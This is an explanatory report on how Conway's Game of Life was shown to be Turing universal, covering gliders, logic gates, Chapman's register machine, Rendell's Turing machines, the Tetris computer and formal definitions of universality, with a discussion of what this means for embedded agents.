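# What the Turing universality of Conway's Game of Life settles about embedded agents

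## What is the Game of Life, and what would it mean for an agent to be part of it?

Conway's Game of Life, usually just called "Life", is a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that are each in one of finitely many states and all update together by one local rule. In Life, the grid is an infinite checkerboard and each cell is either live or dead. The Cambridge mathematician John Horton Conway introduced Life in 1970. Martin Gardner brought it to the public that year in his *Scientific American* column, which grew into three chapters of his book *Wheels, Life, and Other Mathematical Amusements*. The player only chooses which cells are live at the start, and the rule determines everything after that.

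Life can run any computer program, which is one reason people who study agency (what it takes for something to perceive, decide and act) use it as a toy universe. Its physics can be written in three lines, which leaves little room for hidden assumptions about what an agent is.

### The rule, by hand

Every cell has eight neighbours, diagonals included. One update of the whole grid is a generation, and it works like this:

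- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.
- Every other cell is dead in the next generation.

Durand and Róka (1998), in *The Game of Life*, give an equivalent version of the rule that is quicker to apply by hand. It uses the number of live cells in the three-by-three square centered on a cell, including the cell itself. If the total is three, the cell will be live at the next step. If it is four, the cell stays as it is. Otherwise, it will be dead.

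A row of four live cells, the opening example in Johnston and Greene's textbook *Conway's Game of Life*, shows the rule at work:

```
generation 0     generation 1     generation 2

. . . . . .      . . # # . .      . . # # . .
. # # # # .      . . # # . .      . # . . # .
. . . . . .      . . # # . .      . . # # . .
```

Generation 0 is a row of four live cells. Each end cell has one live neighbour and dies, while the two middle cells have two each and survive. The dead cells directly above and below each middle cell touch exactly three live cells, so they come alive. The result is a solid rectangle two cells wide and three high. In the next step, its four corners have three live neighbours each and survive, while the two cells in the middle row have five each and die. The dead cells immediately to the left and right of that middle row each touch three live cells and come alive. This leaves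 a six-celled ring that Life players call a beehive. Each of its cells has two live neighbours and no dead cell nearby has exactly three, so it never changes again.

The result depends on all cells updating at once. If we had removed the dying end cells before looking for births, the dead cells above the row would have had two live neighbours instead of three, and no beehive would have formed. Gardner reports that Conway advised people playing on a board to mark each death with a second black counter and each birth with a white one, then check the whole board before removing the dead.

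Because a cell responds only to its immediate neighbours, no influence can cross the grid faster than one cell per generation, a limit Conway called the speed of light. To predict a single cell 100 generations ahead, an agent in Life would need the present state of a square 201 cells across, centred on that cell, and nothing beyond it.

### Blocks, gliders, guns and ash

A pattern here is a Life configuration with finitely many live cells. The most common patterns are tiny. Four live cells in a two-by-two square form a block. Each of them has three live neighbours, and the block never changes. Three live cells in a row form a blinker, which alternates between horizontal and vertical forever.

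The glider has five live cells. After two generations its shape reappears shifted and reflected, and after four it reappears exactly, one cell further along a diagonal. It therefore travels at a quarter of the speed of light, which in Life is one cell per generation. The cells themselves are fixed places on the grid. Live cells at the back die and new ones come alive at the front, so the shape persists even though the cells that make it up change. Anything that moves in Life does so by rebuilding itself a little further on, which is much harder for a large machine than for five cells.

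Conway conjectured that no pattern could grow without limit, and offered $50 to whoever proved or disproved this by the end of 1970. Bill Gosper and a group at MIT won the prize that November with a glider gun, a pattern that returns to its original form every 30 generations and releases a new glider each time. Each glider adds five live cells, so the population grows without limit.

An eater absorbs gliders, such as those a gun produces. The standard eater, also known as the fishhook, is a still arrangement of seven live cells. When a glider hits it along the right path, the glider vanishes and the eater, briefly deformed, returns to its original shape. LifeWiki's *Eater 1/Snippet* credits Gosper with noticing this in 1971 and gives the recovery time as four generations, the fastest of any known glider eater. Among the small objects, the eater comes closest to repairing itself, but it recovers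 from only a narrow class of damage, and a glider that arrives on the wrong path can destroy it.

Textbooks show all of these in isolation, but a Life grid that nobody has arranged mixes such objects together. The R-pentomino, for example, is a clump of five live cells that Conway followed for 460 generations without seeing it settle. Gary Filipski and Brad Morgan at Case Western Reserve University later established that it settles after 1,103 generations, having sent off six gliders and left behind eight blocks, four beehives, four blinkers, a boat, a ship and a loaf (the last three are small still objects like the beehive). Life players call such leftovers ash, and this report uses the word for the small stable and oscillating objects, scattered in no particular order, that random regions of Life settle into.

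Unless someone has cleared the area in advance, a pattern in Life will probably be surrounded by ash, which is what remains once the initial turmoil has died down. Ash is sparse. LifeWiki's *Soup* reports that finite soups, or random starting regions, in which a quarter to a half of the cells begin live end up with a density of about 0.0287, or one live cell in 35. But if a machine's parts signal to one another with gliders, a single stray block in the path of one glider is enough to change what happens next.

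### Turing machines and computable functions

The claim that Life can run any program requires a definition of "any program", and the usual one is based on the Turing machine, a minimal computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape of squares, each holding one symbol, and a head that sits over one square at a time. The machine is always in one of finitely many internal states. For every combination of state and symbol under the head, a finite table lists which symbol to write, whether to step left or right, and which state to enter next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example that adds two whole numbers. It writes the number n as a row of n + 1 ones, so for 3 + 4 the tape holds four ones, a zero, and five more ones. The machine erases the leftmost one, moves right to the zero, changes it to a one, then returns to the left end and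 erases another one. This leaves eight ones, which represent 7. Four working states are enough, and the same table adds any other pair of whole numbers.

A function is computable if some Turing machine, given any permitted input on its tape, eventually stops with the right output. The definition sets no limit on time or tape, so some computable functions would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis that every function anyone could calculate by following a definite procedure is computable in this sense. Some functions are not computable. Turing proved, for instance, that no machine can take the table of an arbitrary Turing machine and decide in every case whether that machine will ever print a zero.

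Turing also found that a single machine can imitate any other Turing machine. This universal Turing machine starts with a description of the other machine and its input on the tape, then imitates it step by step. A system is Turing universal if, given a suitable starting arrangement, it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Gardner took Gosper's gun as a hint that Life might be universal, with gliders as the pulses that carry information, and people have since built working computers in Life this way.

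### Two pictures of an agent

The textbook agent is separate from its world. It receives observations through one channel and sends out actions through another, and nothing outside can interfere with what happens inside it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and affects it only with the controller. To him the game is a function from button presses to pixels, and his task is to find the presses that lead to the best score. They also suppose that he can hold the entire game in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but he never has to think about himself, because he isn't part of the game.

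The mathematical version of Alexei is AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed and weights each by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the program that generates that environment. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI itself is not computable, so no program running inside one of those environments could be AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant describe it as made of a different and more powerful sort of stuff than its world.

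Their other character, Emmy, is an embedded agent, which means she lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same stuff as her environment, with no protected boundary and no ready-made channels for input and output. She is also smaller than her environment, so she cannot store a complete model of it. Because she is made of parts, she can reason about them and alter them, for better or worse.

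Even the word "choose" is hard to define for Emmy. Alexei can ask what the game would return for each button, but Emmy's action is itself a fact about the world that contains her. Suppose she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take action A. The ordinary way to assess action B is to calculate the average outcome given that she takes B. The probability that she takes B is zero, so the calculation divides zero by zero. Demski and Garrabrant treat this as an open problem in decision theory, and I see no sign that moving Emmy to a simpler universe would solve it.

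### An agent made of cells

Life makes the problem easier to see, because nothing in the grid marks where an agent stops. Suppose someone draws an enormous pattern and calls it an agent. Some of its cells serve as memory, some serve as sensors, and some release gliders to act on things. A live cell in the memory follows the same rule as a live cell in a block of ash a thousand cells away. A glider that carries a signal between parts of the agent is the same five-cell pattern as one that drifts in from outside.

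An observer can still choose any finite set of cells and call it the agent. The agent's next state depends only on those cells and the ring of cells that touch them. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) builds a formal account of embedded agents on this fact, with Life as its example of a suitable world. It divides the agent into input, output and internal cells. It proves that if the input cells are exactly the boundary that the internal cells depend on, the textbook picture applies again, and the agent behaves like a policy with memory interacting with an environment that it only partly observes.

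The theorem is useful, but its condition makes everything that crosses the boundary count as input. If a stray glider crosses it and destroys the agent's memory, the agent has formally received an observation and updated its internal state. The theorem applies to the wrecked pattern as well as to a working one. Alexei never faces this problem because nothing in the video game can alter his brain. Lewandowski and colleagues use Life to show that worlds of the right kind exist and to study the limits on any agent inside one. They do not propose that anyone program an agent in Life. One limit is that the agent is always smaller than its world, because its pattern is finite and the grid is infinite.

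Emmy's trouble with choice also takes a concrete form here. The starting grid fixes every later generation, including the agent's actions. To find out what the agent would have done in other circumstances, someone has to cut the pattern out, put it into a different grid and run the rule again. The person asking chooses which grids to try. An agent that does well when every cell outside it is dead may not last a hundred generations among ash.

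The usual demonstrations that Life can run any program take place on grids where the designer chooses the machine and everything around it, places the input, and knows where to look for the answer. If an agent's decision rule is computable, it is a program, so some pattern in Life will carry it out under those conditions. It is a separate question whether that pattern could keep itself intact, find out what lies beyond its edge, or clear away debris and build something in its place.

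## How do you build a computer out of gliders?

A computer needs bits (ones and zeros), parts that combine them, somewhere to store them, and a way to carry them from place to place. Computers built in Life use gliders for most of this. The builder picks a line for gliders to travel along and a series of time slots, 30 generations apart if a Gosper gun supplies the gliders. A glider in a slot stands for 1 and an empty slot for 0. The slots are the builder's convention and aren't marked in the grid, so the computer works only if every part is placed so that its gliders arrive on time.

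### Logic from collisions

Two gliders that meet at the right position and time both vanish within four generations. Durand and Róka call this a crash and build the three basic logic gates from it.

A NOT gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. It uses one gun, whose stream crosses the path of the input, A. If A is a glider, it crashes into a glider from the gun and nothing comes out. If A is an empty slot, the gun's glider flies on and becomes the output. The gate needs the gun because a 0 is the absence of a glider, so something has to supply the glider when a 0 becomes a 1.

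An AND gate gives 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Here the gun's stream crosses the path of A first and the path of B second. An eater beyond the second crossing absorbs any glider from the gun that gets that far. The output is whatever continues along B's path:

| A | B | Where the stream crosses A's path | Where the stream crosses B's path | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The gun's glider passes | It meets nothing and flies into the eater | 0 |
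| 0 | 1 | The gun's glider passes | It crashes into B and both vanish | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | A and the gun's glider vanish | Nothing arrives | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | A and the gun's glider vanish | B passes | 1 |

A never reaches the output. Its only effect is to remove the glider that would have destroyed B.

An OR gate uses two guns. The first gun's stream crosses inputs A and B, so a glider from it survives only if both are 0. That glider then collides with one from the second gun, destroying both. The second gun's stream is the output, so it contains a glider unless both inputs are 0.

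Connecting logic gates is harder than building them. The NOT gate turns its signal 90 degrees, while the AND and OR gates send theirs out parallel to the inputs, so a builder also needs a way to turn a signal without inverting it. Rendell (2014) notes in *Turing Machine Universality of the Game of Life* that two streams straight from Gosper guns cannot cross without collisions, although streams with one glider every 60 generations can. Most circuits also need the same bit in two places. Conway's original copier carried data in only one slot out of ten and used the gliders in the other slots to make the copies.

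### The kickback reaction

If two gliders collide in a slightly different alignment, one vanishes and the other heads back the way it came, on a path one cell to the side. Life players call this a kickback.

It can thin out a stream of gliders. Two guns fire parallel streams in opposite directions, and a single glider bounces back and forth between them, removing one glider at each bounce. If the streams are the right distance apart, every fourth glider disappears from each. A third gun then fires across them, and only those of its gliders that arrive at a gap get through. This thins its stream from one glider every 30 generations to one every 120.

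David Buckingham and Mark Niemiec combined these pieces into an adder in the mid-1980s. Two binary numbers enter as streams of gliders, lowest digit first, with one slot every 60 generations. Their sum leaves as a third stream. The difficult part is the carry, which has to wait for the next pair of digits. In the adder's second stage, a kickback sends the carry glider into another collision that leaves an eater. The eater stays in place until another glider hits it, which produces a new carry glider 60 generations after the old one. In Rendell's example, the adder computes 14 + 3 = 17 in 900 generations.

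### A number stored as a distance

The adder can handle numbers of any length because the digits stream through it, but it cannot store them. A finite circuit of gates has finite memory, so it cannot replace a Turing machine's endless tape. Conway got around this by storing a whole number as the position of a single block.

The block sits on a diagonal, and its distance from a fixed zero point represents the number. A group of gliders fired at it from one end of the diagonal pushes it one step further away, which adds 1. A different group, fired in the same direction, pulls it one step closer, which subtracts 1. Because the grid is infinite, one block can store a number of any size. Conway's design needed 30 gliders to add 1. In 1990 Dean Hickerson built a working version, now known as sliding-block memory, that needs three gliders to add 1 and two to subtract 1. During each subtraction an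 extra glider crosses the pattern, and the subtraction destroys that glider if the block has reached zero, so the rest of the machine can test for zero by checking whether the glider comes out.

Storage of this kind suits a register machine, a simple computer with a fixed number of registers that each hold a whole number. Its instructions can add 1 to a register, or subtract 1, or jump to a different instruction if the register is already at zero. To add register 1 to register 2, it repeatedly subtracts 1 from the first and adds 1 to the second until the first reaches zero. A register machine can compute anything that a Turing machine can, because it can store the tape on each side of the head as a binary number. Moving the head then doubles one number and halves the other.

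Conway argued in the 1982 book *Winning Ways* that all the parts for such a machine existed. Durand and Róka believed they had found a mistake in the argument. Gates that run on fast guns keep producing output between the times valid results reach the end of the circuit, and in a register machine each stray output could shift a block. Slower guns would prevent this, but in Conway's design they are also bigger, which makes the circuit longer and so requires even slower guns.

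Paul Chapman got a complete machine working in 2002. It has 12 registers along the top and 87 rows of instructions below. A lightweight spaceship, a small pattern that travels horizontally or vertically at one cell every two generations, sets off each instruction by flying along its row. Where the path splits, one spaceship goes on to change a register and another goes back to start the next instruction.

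Chapman's machine is universal, meaning it can simulate any other register machine, but its input is hard to prepare. The user has to encode the simulated machine's program and data as five numbers and place five blocks at the matching starting distances. Each number encodes a list as a product of prime powers. If the simulated machine has two registers that both hold 1, the list becomes 2¹ × 3¹ = 6 and the block starts six steps out. After the machine has added them, one register holds 2 and the other 0, so the block ends up at 2² × 3⁰ = 4. The user has to measure that distance and factorise it to read the result, 1 + 1 = 2. These numbers grow so fast that, according to Rendell, the running time becomes excessive for programs of more than three or four instructions.

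Chapman later rebuilt the machine from still objects that react only when a glider arrives. The new version had its own timing fault. A signal preparing a later instruction could overtake the slower signal still passing through the machine, and two instructions would then run at once, followed by more. The fix was to insert instructions that do nothing, so that the fast signal arrives late enough.

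### A Turing machine, one cycle at a time

Rendell wanted a machine whose input and output anyone could read, so he built a Turing machine directly. The first version, finished in 2000, has three states and three symbols (0, 1 and 2, with 0 as the blank). Its program doubles a row of ones.

The machine's table of rules is a three-by-three grid of memory cells, with a row for each state and a column for each symbol. Each memory cell is a loop with room for eight gliders, which take 240 generations to go round. The pattern of gliders and gaps encodes the rule for that combination of state and symbol. One slot is for the direction to move, three are for the symbol to write and four are for the next state. The fanout, a part that Rendell discovered, copies the gliders on every lap. One copy goes round again, and the other runs into a stream of gliders that blocks the exit.

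The tape consists of two stacks, one for the symbols to the left of the head and one for those to the right. In a stack, the last symbol in is the first out. Each stack cell traps gliders between two streams, and kickbacks send each trapped glider back and forth between the streams for as long as the guns keep firing. A cell has room for three gliders, enough to represent eight symbols. The symbol under the head is in neither stack, because it is on its way through the machine.

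Suppose the machine is in state 0 and has just read a 1. The cycle goes as follows:

1. Each row compares the incoming state with its own stored number, and each column does the same with the incoming symbol. The row for state 0 launches a middleweight spaceship, a slightly larger relative of the lightweight one. The column for symbol 1 launches a lightweight spaceship.
2. The two spaceships collide beside the right memory cell and leave a block. A nearby oscillator turns the block into a glider, which opens a gap in the stream at the exit. The cell's gliders escape through the gap and hit a line of eight lightweight spaceships flying past. Each glider destroys one spaceship, so from here on a missing spaceship stands for 1.
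3. At the edge of the grid the signal splits. The rule for state 0 and symbol 1 is to write 2, move left and go to state 1. The part with the next state goes round a long delay loop back to the rows.
4. The 2 goes onto the right-hand stack, and the left-hand stack gives up its nearest symbol. This has the same effect as writing a 2 and moving the head one square to the left. The symbol that comes off the stack, a 0 in this case, goes to the columns and the next cycle begins.

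Each machine cycle takes 11,040 generations, or 46 laps of a memory cell. Pushing a symbol onto a stack moves all the others one place along, in a wave that travels outwards. The machine starts its next cycle without waiting for the wave to reach the end. An empty memory cell represents the halting rule. No glider comes out of it to set the stacks in motion, so the calculation stops, although the guns keep firing.

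The builder enters the input by putting gliders in the stack cells of the starting pattern, and an observer reads the output by checking which stack cells contain gliders when the machine halts. A tape that starts with two ones has four after 15 cycles. Reading the stacks is much easier than checking the position of one of Chapman's blocks, but it still takes someone outside the grid who knows where the stacks are and what the trapped gliders mean.

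### Universal machines and an endless tape

The 2000 machine can only double rows of ones. To make it do something else, the builder has to change the gliders in the memory cells. Rendell's universal machine of 2010 has a larger table, which *A Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life* gives as 13 states and 8 symbols. The user can make this machine do something else by changing only what is on the tape.

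The left part of that tape is a copy of the tape of the machine being imitated. The right part lists its rules. Each rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move, and how many places left or right to go for the next rule, with one distance for reading a 0 and another for reading a 1. The head goes back and forth between the two parts. It writes a symbol on the copied tape, moves, reads the new symbol, returns to the list and counts along to the next rule. Counting takes time, so the order of the list matters. If the rules are in random order, the time per step grows roughly as the cube of the number of rules.

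Imitating another machine is slow. A version of the doubling program that needs 29 steps on its own takes 6,113 steps inside the universal machine, and each of those steps takes 18,960 generations of Life. Multiplying four by four takes over a billion generations. A laptop ran them in 21 minutes with Hashlife, an algorithm that saves and reuses the results for arrangements of cells it has already computed.

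The 2010 machine had a fixed length of tape, with 72 cells in each stack, so a calculation that needed more would have run off the end. Filling the starting grid with infinitely many empty stack cells would fix this, but the machine would no longer be a finite pattern. In 2011, Rendell solved the problem by having the tape built while the machine runs.

Convoys of rakes add new cells to a stack. A rake is a moving pattern that releases gliders as it travels. Convoys on either side of the stack fire gliders towards its far end, where the gliders meet from opposite directions. The first collisions leave still objects, which are blocks, eaters, boats, ponds and ships. Later gliders turn some of these into the oscillating parts of a stack cell, and the last few connect the new cell to the old ones. Rendell designed the process backwards, starting with a finished cell and removing one part after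 another until he reached empty space.

LifeWiki's *Fully universal Turing machine* lists three versions, which differ mainly in the kind of rake they use. In the final version, the rakes travel at half the speed of light and the stacks grow at one-eighth the speed of light, faster than the machine can use them. The pattern starts with about 692,000 live cells. By the time it has doubled a row of three ones, it has 971 million, about two-thirds of them in gliders.

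This version also takes in its data differently. It starts with short stacks, and a long line of gliders carries the symbols in from outside before the calculation begins. Three eaters keep the rest of the machine from interfering while the stacks fill, and the last three gliders in the line destroy those eaters. Loading 61 symbols takes 240,000 generations. Because the input arrives from outside the machine under the ordinary rule of Life, this is closer to perception than anything in the earlier designs. But Rendell chose every glider in the line, and the machine accepts them only on one path and with the right spacing.

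### Later computers

Adam P. Goucher's 2009 computer-constructor descends from Chapman's second machine and is made entirely of five kinds of still object: beehives, blocks, boats, eaters and tubs. According to LifeWiki's *Universal computer*, it has three binary tapes, one for the program, one for data and one for markers. The space it needs therefore grows in proportion to the amount of data, rather than exponentially as in a register machine. The program is loaded onto its tape at the start. Results can stay on the data tape, to be read digit by digit, or a construction arm can fire gliders to build them as new objects in the grid. Goucher used only simple still parts so that the machine could in principle build a copy of itself.

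Rendell gives sizes and running times for most of these early machines, and LifeWiki gives the size of the 2011 one:

| Machine | Live cells at the start | Area in cells | A sample job, in generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendell's Turing machine, 2000 | 36,500 | 1,700 × 1,600 | Double two ones: 165,600 |
| Chapman's register machine, 2002 | 240,000 | 3,800 × 18,860 | Add 1 and 1: 32.5 million |
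| Chapman's machine of still objects | 262,000 | 21,300 × 19,400 | Add 1 and 1: 75 million |
| Goucher's computer-constructor, 2009 | 482,000 | 84,600 × 73,400 | – |
| Rendell's universal machine, 2010 | – | 12,690 × 12,652 | Double three ones: 116 million |
| Rendell's machine with a growing tape, 2011 | 692,013 | 81,157 × 81,133 | Double three ones: 141 million |

More recent designs look like ordinary computers. In 2016 Nicolas Loizeau made a programmable 8-bit computer, which works on eight binary digits at a time, from four kinds of part: a gun that fires every 60 generations, a reflector that turns gliders through 90 degrees, a duplicator and an eater. A version easier to scale up followed in 2021. In December 2024 a member of the ConwayLife forums who goes by "blah" presented a 32-bit processor called the 323. It has 15 registers and keeps its program and data in the same memory, as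 most real computers do, and its designer laid it out to run efficiently under Hashlife. In both Loizeau's computer and the 323, the program is part of the pattern, so a user loads it by editing cells before the run and reads the results from registers or memory afterwards.

### Tetris, and how a move gets in

All of these machines receive everything they need at the start. A game also needs input while it runs, because the player responds to what happens. In 2013 someone on a programming-puzzle site asked for a working game of Tetris in Life. An answer came four years later, and Hackaday's *Building a Working Game of Tetris in Conway's Game of Life* (2017) reported that it had all seven shapes, movement, rotation and drops.

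*Build a working game of Tetris in Conway's Game of Life* (PhiNotPi, El'endia Starman, K Zhang and colleagues, 2017) explains that the builders hardly dealt with gliders. They used a ready-made metacell, a large Life pattern that behaves as a single cell of another cellular automaton. It is 2,048 cells across, and its builder can set the rule it follows. The team worked out four simple rules under which a handful of metacells make a wire or a gate, then designed a 16-bit processor from these wires and gates. The processor has 11 instructions. The team left out NOT because it would have to produce a signal where none had arrived, the same difficulty that Durand and Róka's gate solves with a gun. The Tetris program is just under 300 instructions long.

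The finished computer measures 1,436 by 5,082 metacells, or about 2.9 million by 10.4 million Life cells, of which between 29 and 79 billion are live. One step of a metacell takes 35,328 generations, and a signal needs 11 steps, or nearly 390,000 generations, to cross one of the standard tiles that make up the circuits. The team said the computer could be run, but only very slowly and only with Hashlife.

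The game's display is a region of the computer's memory. Addresses 10 to 31 hold the board, 5 to 8 hold the next piece and 3 holds the score. The player moves by writing a number to address 1, where 2 moves the piece left, 8 moves it right, 4 moves it down, and 1 and 16 rotate it. The program reads this address, carries out the move and clears the address for the next one.

To enter the number, the player stops the simulation, changes the contents of address 1 by hand and restarts it, since nothing in the pattern does this. The original challenge specified this kind of input and offered a tie-break for the design that required the fewest altered cells. A move changes only one bit in the game, but it requires changing many cells in Life, because each bit of memory is a pair of metacells that keep each other switched on, and a metacell has 64,691 live cells when on and 23,920 when off. For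 people who simply want to play, the team recommends a separate program that imitates the processor without using Life.

The Tetris computer is the one machine here that responds to an outside world, and it does so because the player suspends the rule of Life at every move. Like Alexei, the player is outside the game. An embedded agent would have to press "left" by sending gliders to the correct metacells at the correct time, and the Tetris computer has no input channel for them.

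## What exactly has been proved when Life is called Turing universal?

The Tetris computer has a fixed amount of memory, and however large that amount is, the computer is weaker than a Turing machine. A machine with n bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states. Without outside input, it must stop or return to an earlier state within 2ⁿ steps, and if it returns to one, it repeats itself forever. Running it for 2ⁿ steps therefore shows whether it will ever stop. The question of whether a given Turing machine ever stops on a given input is called the halting problem. No method can answer it for every Turing machine, because a Turing machine can keep moving onto fresh tape.

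The statement that Life can compute anything combines two claims. Circuit universality means that for any function with a fixed number of input and output bits, some Life pattern computes it. Durand and Róka treat this as the easy claim, since any reasonable definition of "simulate" will do. Turing universality also requires memory that can grow without limit during the calculation. Buckingham and Niemiec's adder doesn't need such memory, because it only has to store a carry. But multiplying longer numbers requires storing more digits, so any machine with fixed memory fails beyond some length.

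Stephen Wolfram, in *Some Historical Notes*, to his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, observed that people often took the mere existence of gates in Life as proof of universality. The missing part is small, though. Kun (2011), in *Additional Patterns*, sketches why a finite circuit with just two counters can do everything a Turing machine can. Storing the tape as two binary numbers takes four counters, two for the numbers and two for working space. A single counter can then hold all four values, a, b, c and d, as a product of prime powers, the same trick that Chapman's machine uses for its input:

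x = 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ × 5ᶜ × 7ᵈ.

One more counter is enough for the arithmetic. Suppose a is 2, c is 1 and the others are zero, so x is 20. To add 1 to b, the machine multiplies x by 3. It repeatedly takes 1 from the first counter and adds 3 to the second, until the first is empty and the second holds 60. To find out whether c is zero, it checks whether x is divisible by 5. The numbers become very large, but their size doesn't affect what is computable.

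### What the claim has to specify

A Turing machine starts with a finite word on its tape and may eventually stop. Life starts with an infinite grid and never stops. Anyone who claims that one can do the work of the other has to specify four things:

- **Encoding:** the rule that turns an input word into a starting grid.
- **Running time:** how many generations the calculation takes.
- **Halting condition:** the test that shows when the result is ready.
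- **Decoding:** the rule that turns the grid at that point into an output word.

In Rendell's doubling machine, the builder puts gliders in the stack cells, and each machine cycle takes 11,040 generations. The machine halts when it selects an empty memory cell, and the observer checks which stack cells contain gliders.

Myreen and Carneiro (2025), in *GOL in GOL in HOL*, fit most of this into one line. Their theorem concerns a large Life grid that simulates a small one, and it holds for every starting grid S and every number of generations n:

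stepⁿ(S) = read(step^(n × 60 × 586)(build(S)))

Here "step" is one generation of Life. The encoding, "build", replaces each cell of S with a circuit 3,150 cells across, and the decoding, "read", looks at one particular cell in each circuit. Every generation of the small grid takes 60 × 586 = 35,160 generations of the large one. The theorem needs no halting condition because neither grid halts. Turing machines don't appear in the theorem, and Myreen and Carneiro leave that connection to future work.

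### How to make a trivial automaton look universal

Durand and Róka complained that nothing they had read on the subject defined Turing universality for cellular automata, and that such gaps had let false results into the literature. The obvious requirement is that the encoding be computable, meaning that a program can work out any cell's starting state from the input word and the cell's position. This requirement is not enough, because Durand and Róka found an encoding that meets it and still makes the notion of universality meaningless.

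The encoding puts the input word at the start of a single row of cells. The first cell after the word gets a 1 if a universal Turing machine, given that word, halts after exactly one step. The second gets a 1 if it halts after exactly two steps, and so on. All other cells get a 0. A program can compute the value of any cell, since for the hundredth cell after the word, for example, it only has to run the Turing machine for a hundred steps.

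The cellular automaton is the shift, in which every cell copies its right-hand neighbour. Suppose the input word is 101 and the Turing machine halts on it after four steps. The brackets mark the cell that an observer watches:

```
step 0     1  0 [1] 0  0  0  1  0  0
step 1     0  1 [0] 0  0  1  0  0  0
step 2     1  0 [0] 0  1  0  0  0  0
step 3     0  0 [0] 1  0  0  0  0  0
step 4     0  0 [1] 0  0  0  0  0  0
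```

After the start, the observer next sees a 1 at step 4, the step at which the Turing machine halts. If the machine never halted, the observer would never see another 1. The encoder did the computing and the shift only slid a row of digits to the left, yet the shift seems to have solved a problem as hard as any that a Turing machine can tackle.

The same cheat would work in Life with a single glider. The encoder places the glider at a distance matching the number of steps the Turing machine takes to halt, or leaves it out if the machine never halts, and the observer waits to see whether it arrives. Life would then count as universal even if nobody had found a way to build logic gates in it.

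### A finite region on a repeating background

Durand and Róka's remedy allows only starting grids in which a finite block of cells repeats everywhere except in one finite region. The encoder has to compute that region from the input word.

This restriction stops the cheat even though the row in the example has the permitted form, with just three 1s on a background of zeros. The encoder now has to finish, and before it can mark the rest of the row as background, it must determine that there isn't another 1 further along. To do that for every input word, it would have to solve the halting problem.

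The halting condition and the decoding must also be computable from the non-repeating part of the current grid. Durand and Róka considered two stricter halting conditions and rejected both. One required a special state to appear somewhere, but Life has only two states and needs both. The other required the whole grid to settle into a repeating cycle. This would exclude models that compute with colliding billiard balls. It would also exclude Rendell's machine with the growing tape, because its rakes keep adding stack cells after the answer is ready.

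This definition is arguably too generous, because it admits an automaton that only moves a marker one cell further from the input word at each step. The halting test can measure the distance, run the Turing machine for that many steps itself, and report whether it has stopped. The decoder can then run the Turing machine again to get the output. Both functions are computable and always finish, as the definition requires, but they do all the computing except counting the steps.

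*Universality Frontier for Asynchronous Cellular Automata* (2025) uses a definition in which the halting condition is one fixed finite pattern. The counting automaton does not meet this definition because its marker looks the same at every distance. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) go further by limiting how much computation the encoder and decoder may do.

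Life is Turing universal whichever definition is used. Rendell's encoding turns each tape symbol into at most three gliders in one stack cell, which is too simple a step to do any of the computation itself.

### Blank grids and prepared ones

A blank grid is the simplest periodic background, so a computer that works as a finite pattern on a blank grid meets Durand and Róka's definition. But meeting the definition doesn't guarantee that a computer can work on a blank grid. According to Wolfram, Rule 110 (a one-dimensional automaton with two states) and a two-state rule that Roger Banks devised in 1970 both need an infinite repeating background to compute. Rendell makes the same distinction between Turing machines. A weakly universal machine needs infinitely repeated patterns on the tape on either side of its data, while a strongly universal one can start on an otherwise blank tape.

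The blank-grid result is stronger because the pattern has to supply its own memory. On a prepared background, infinitely many parts are already in place and synchronized. Rendell's 2010 machine would have such a background if it started with an endless row of empty stack cells. Myreen and Carneiro's theorem also relies on a prepared grid, because even a dead cell of the small grid becomes a full circuit in the large one. On a blank grid, Chapman's machine gets its memory by pushing blocks further away, and Rendell's 2011 machine builds new stack cells as it goes.

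A blank grid around the machine is still a very particular arrangement, which matters to anyone interested in agents. The machine can push a block out or build a stack cell only because every Life cell in the way is dead when it gets there.

### Who proved it, and when

The dates given for the proof span more than 30 years. Gardner reported in March 1971 that Gosper and Conway had independently shown how to use gliders to simulate a Turing machine. Durand and Róka could not find Gosper's argument and believed he had never published it. *The "Life" cellular automaton*, a December 1975 memo by the computer scientist John McCarthy, treats the matter as settled. It describes the result as the existence of a starting configuration that will run any program, given "suitably encoded" data elsewhere in the plane. Conway's argument appeared in *Winning Ways* in 1982, which LifeWiki gives as the year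 he proved the result.

Conway's design combines gates with a two-register machine, which is the combination that Kun's sketch calls for. Durand and Róka had trouble with it on three counts. They found the register construction very hard to check, Conway had not said precisely what he meant by universality, and there was the timing error, which slower guns could not cure because they lengthen the circuit. They suggested three ways round the error:

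- Find a family of guns that grow more slowly than their periods do. Durand and Róka had heard that one existed but could not get a reference.
- Build only one small universal register machine, so that a single gun slow enough for that circuit would do. They thought a known gun would probably work, but conceded that this was not a formal proof.
- Avoid registers altogether by making Life simulate other cellular automata, including ones that are Turing universal themselves.

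They took the third route, which works with guns of a fixed period but requires a prepared background, because every cell of the simulated automaton becomes a circuit.

In 2002, Wolfram had no doubt that Life was universal, but he wrote that Conway had apparently never completed the register-machine proof and that nobody had yet given a complete and rigorous one. He also noted that the Turing machines people had built in Life had tapes of fixed length, which was true of Rendell's first machine. In November of that year, Chapman announced his universal register machine, which answers the objection about memory because it is a finite pattern whose registers have no upper limit. Rendell later answered the same objection for Turing machines in *A Fully Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life*, using a machine with two stacks that grow continuously.

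Running a machine does not quite prove that it works, because each run tests one input for a limited time. Wolfram warned that constructions like these can contain subtle bugs that appear only under a rare combination of timings, and Chapman's second machine had a fault of roughly this kind. To prove that a machine works on every input, someone has to show that each part does the same thing every time, whatever else is going on. A finite number of checks then covers every case.

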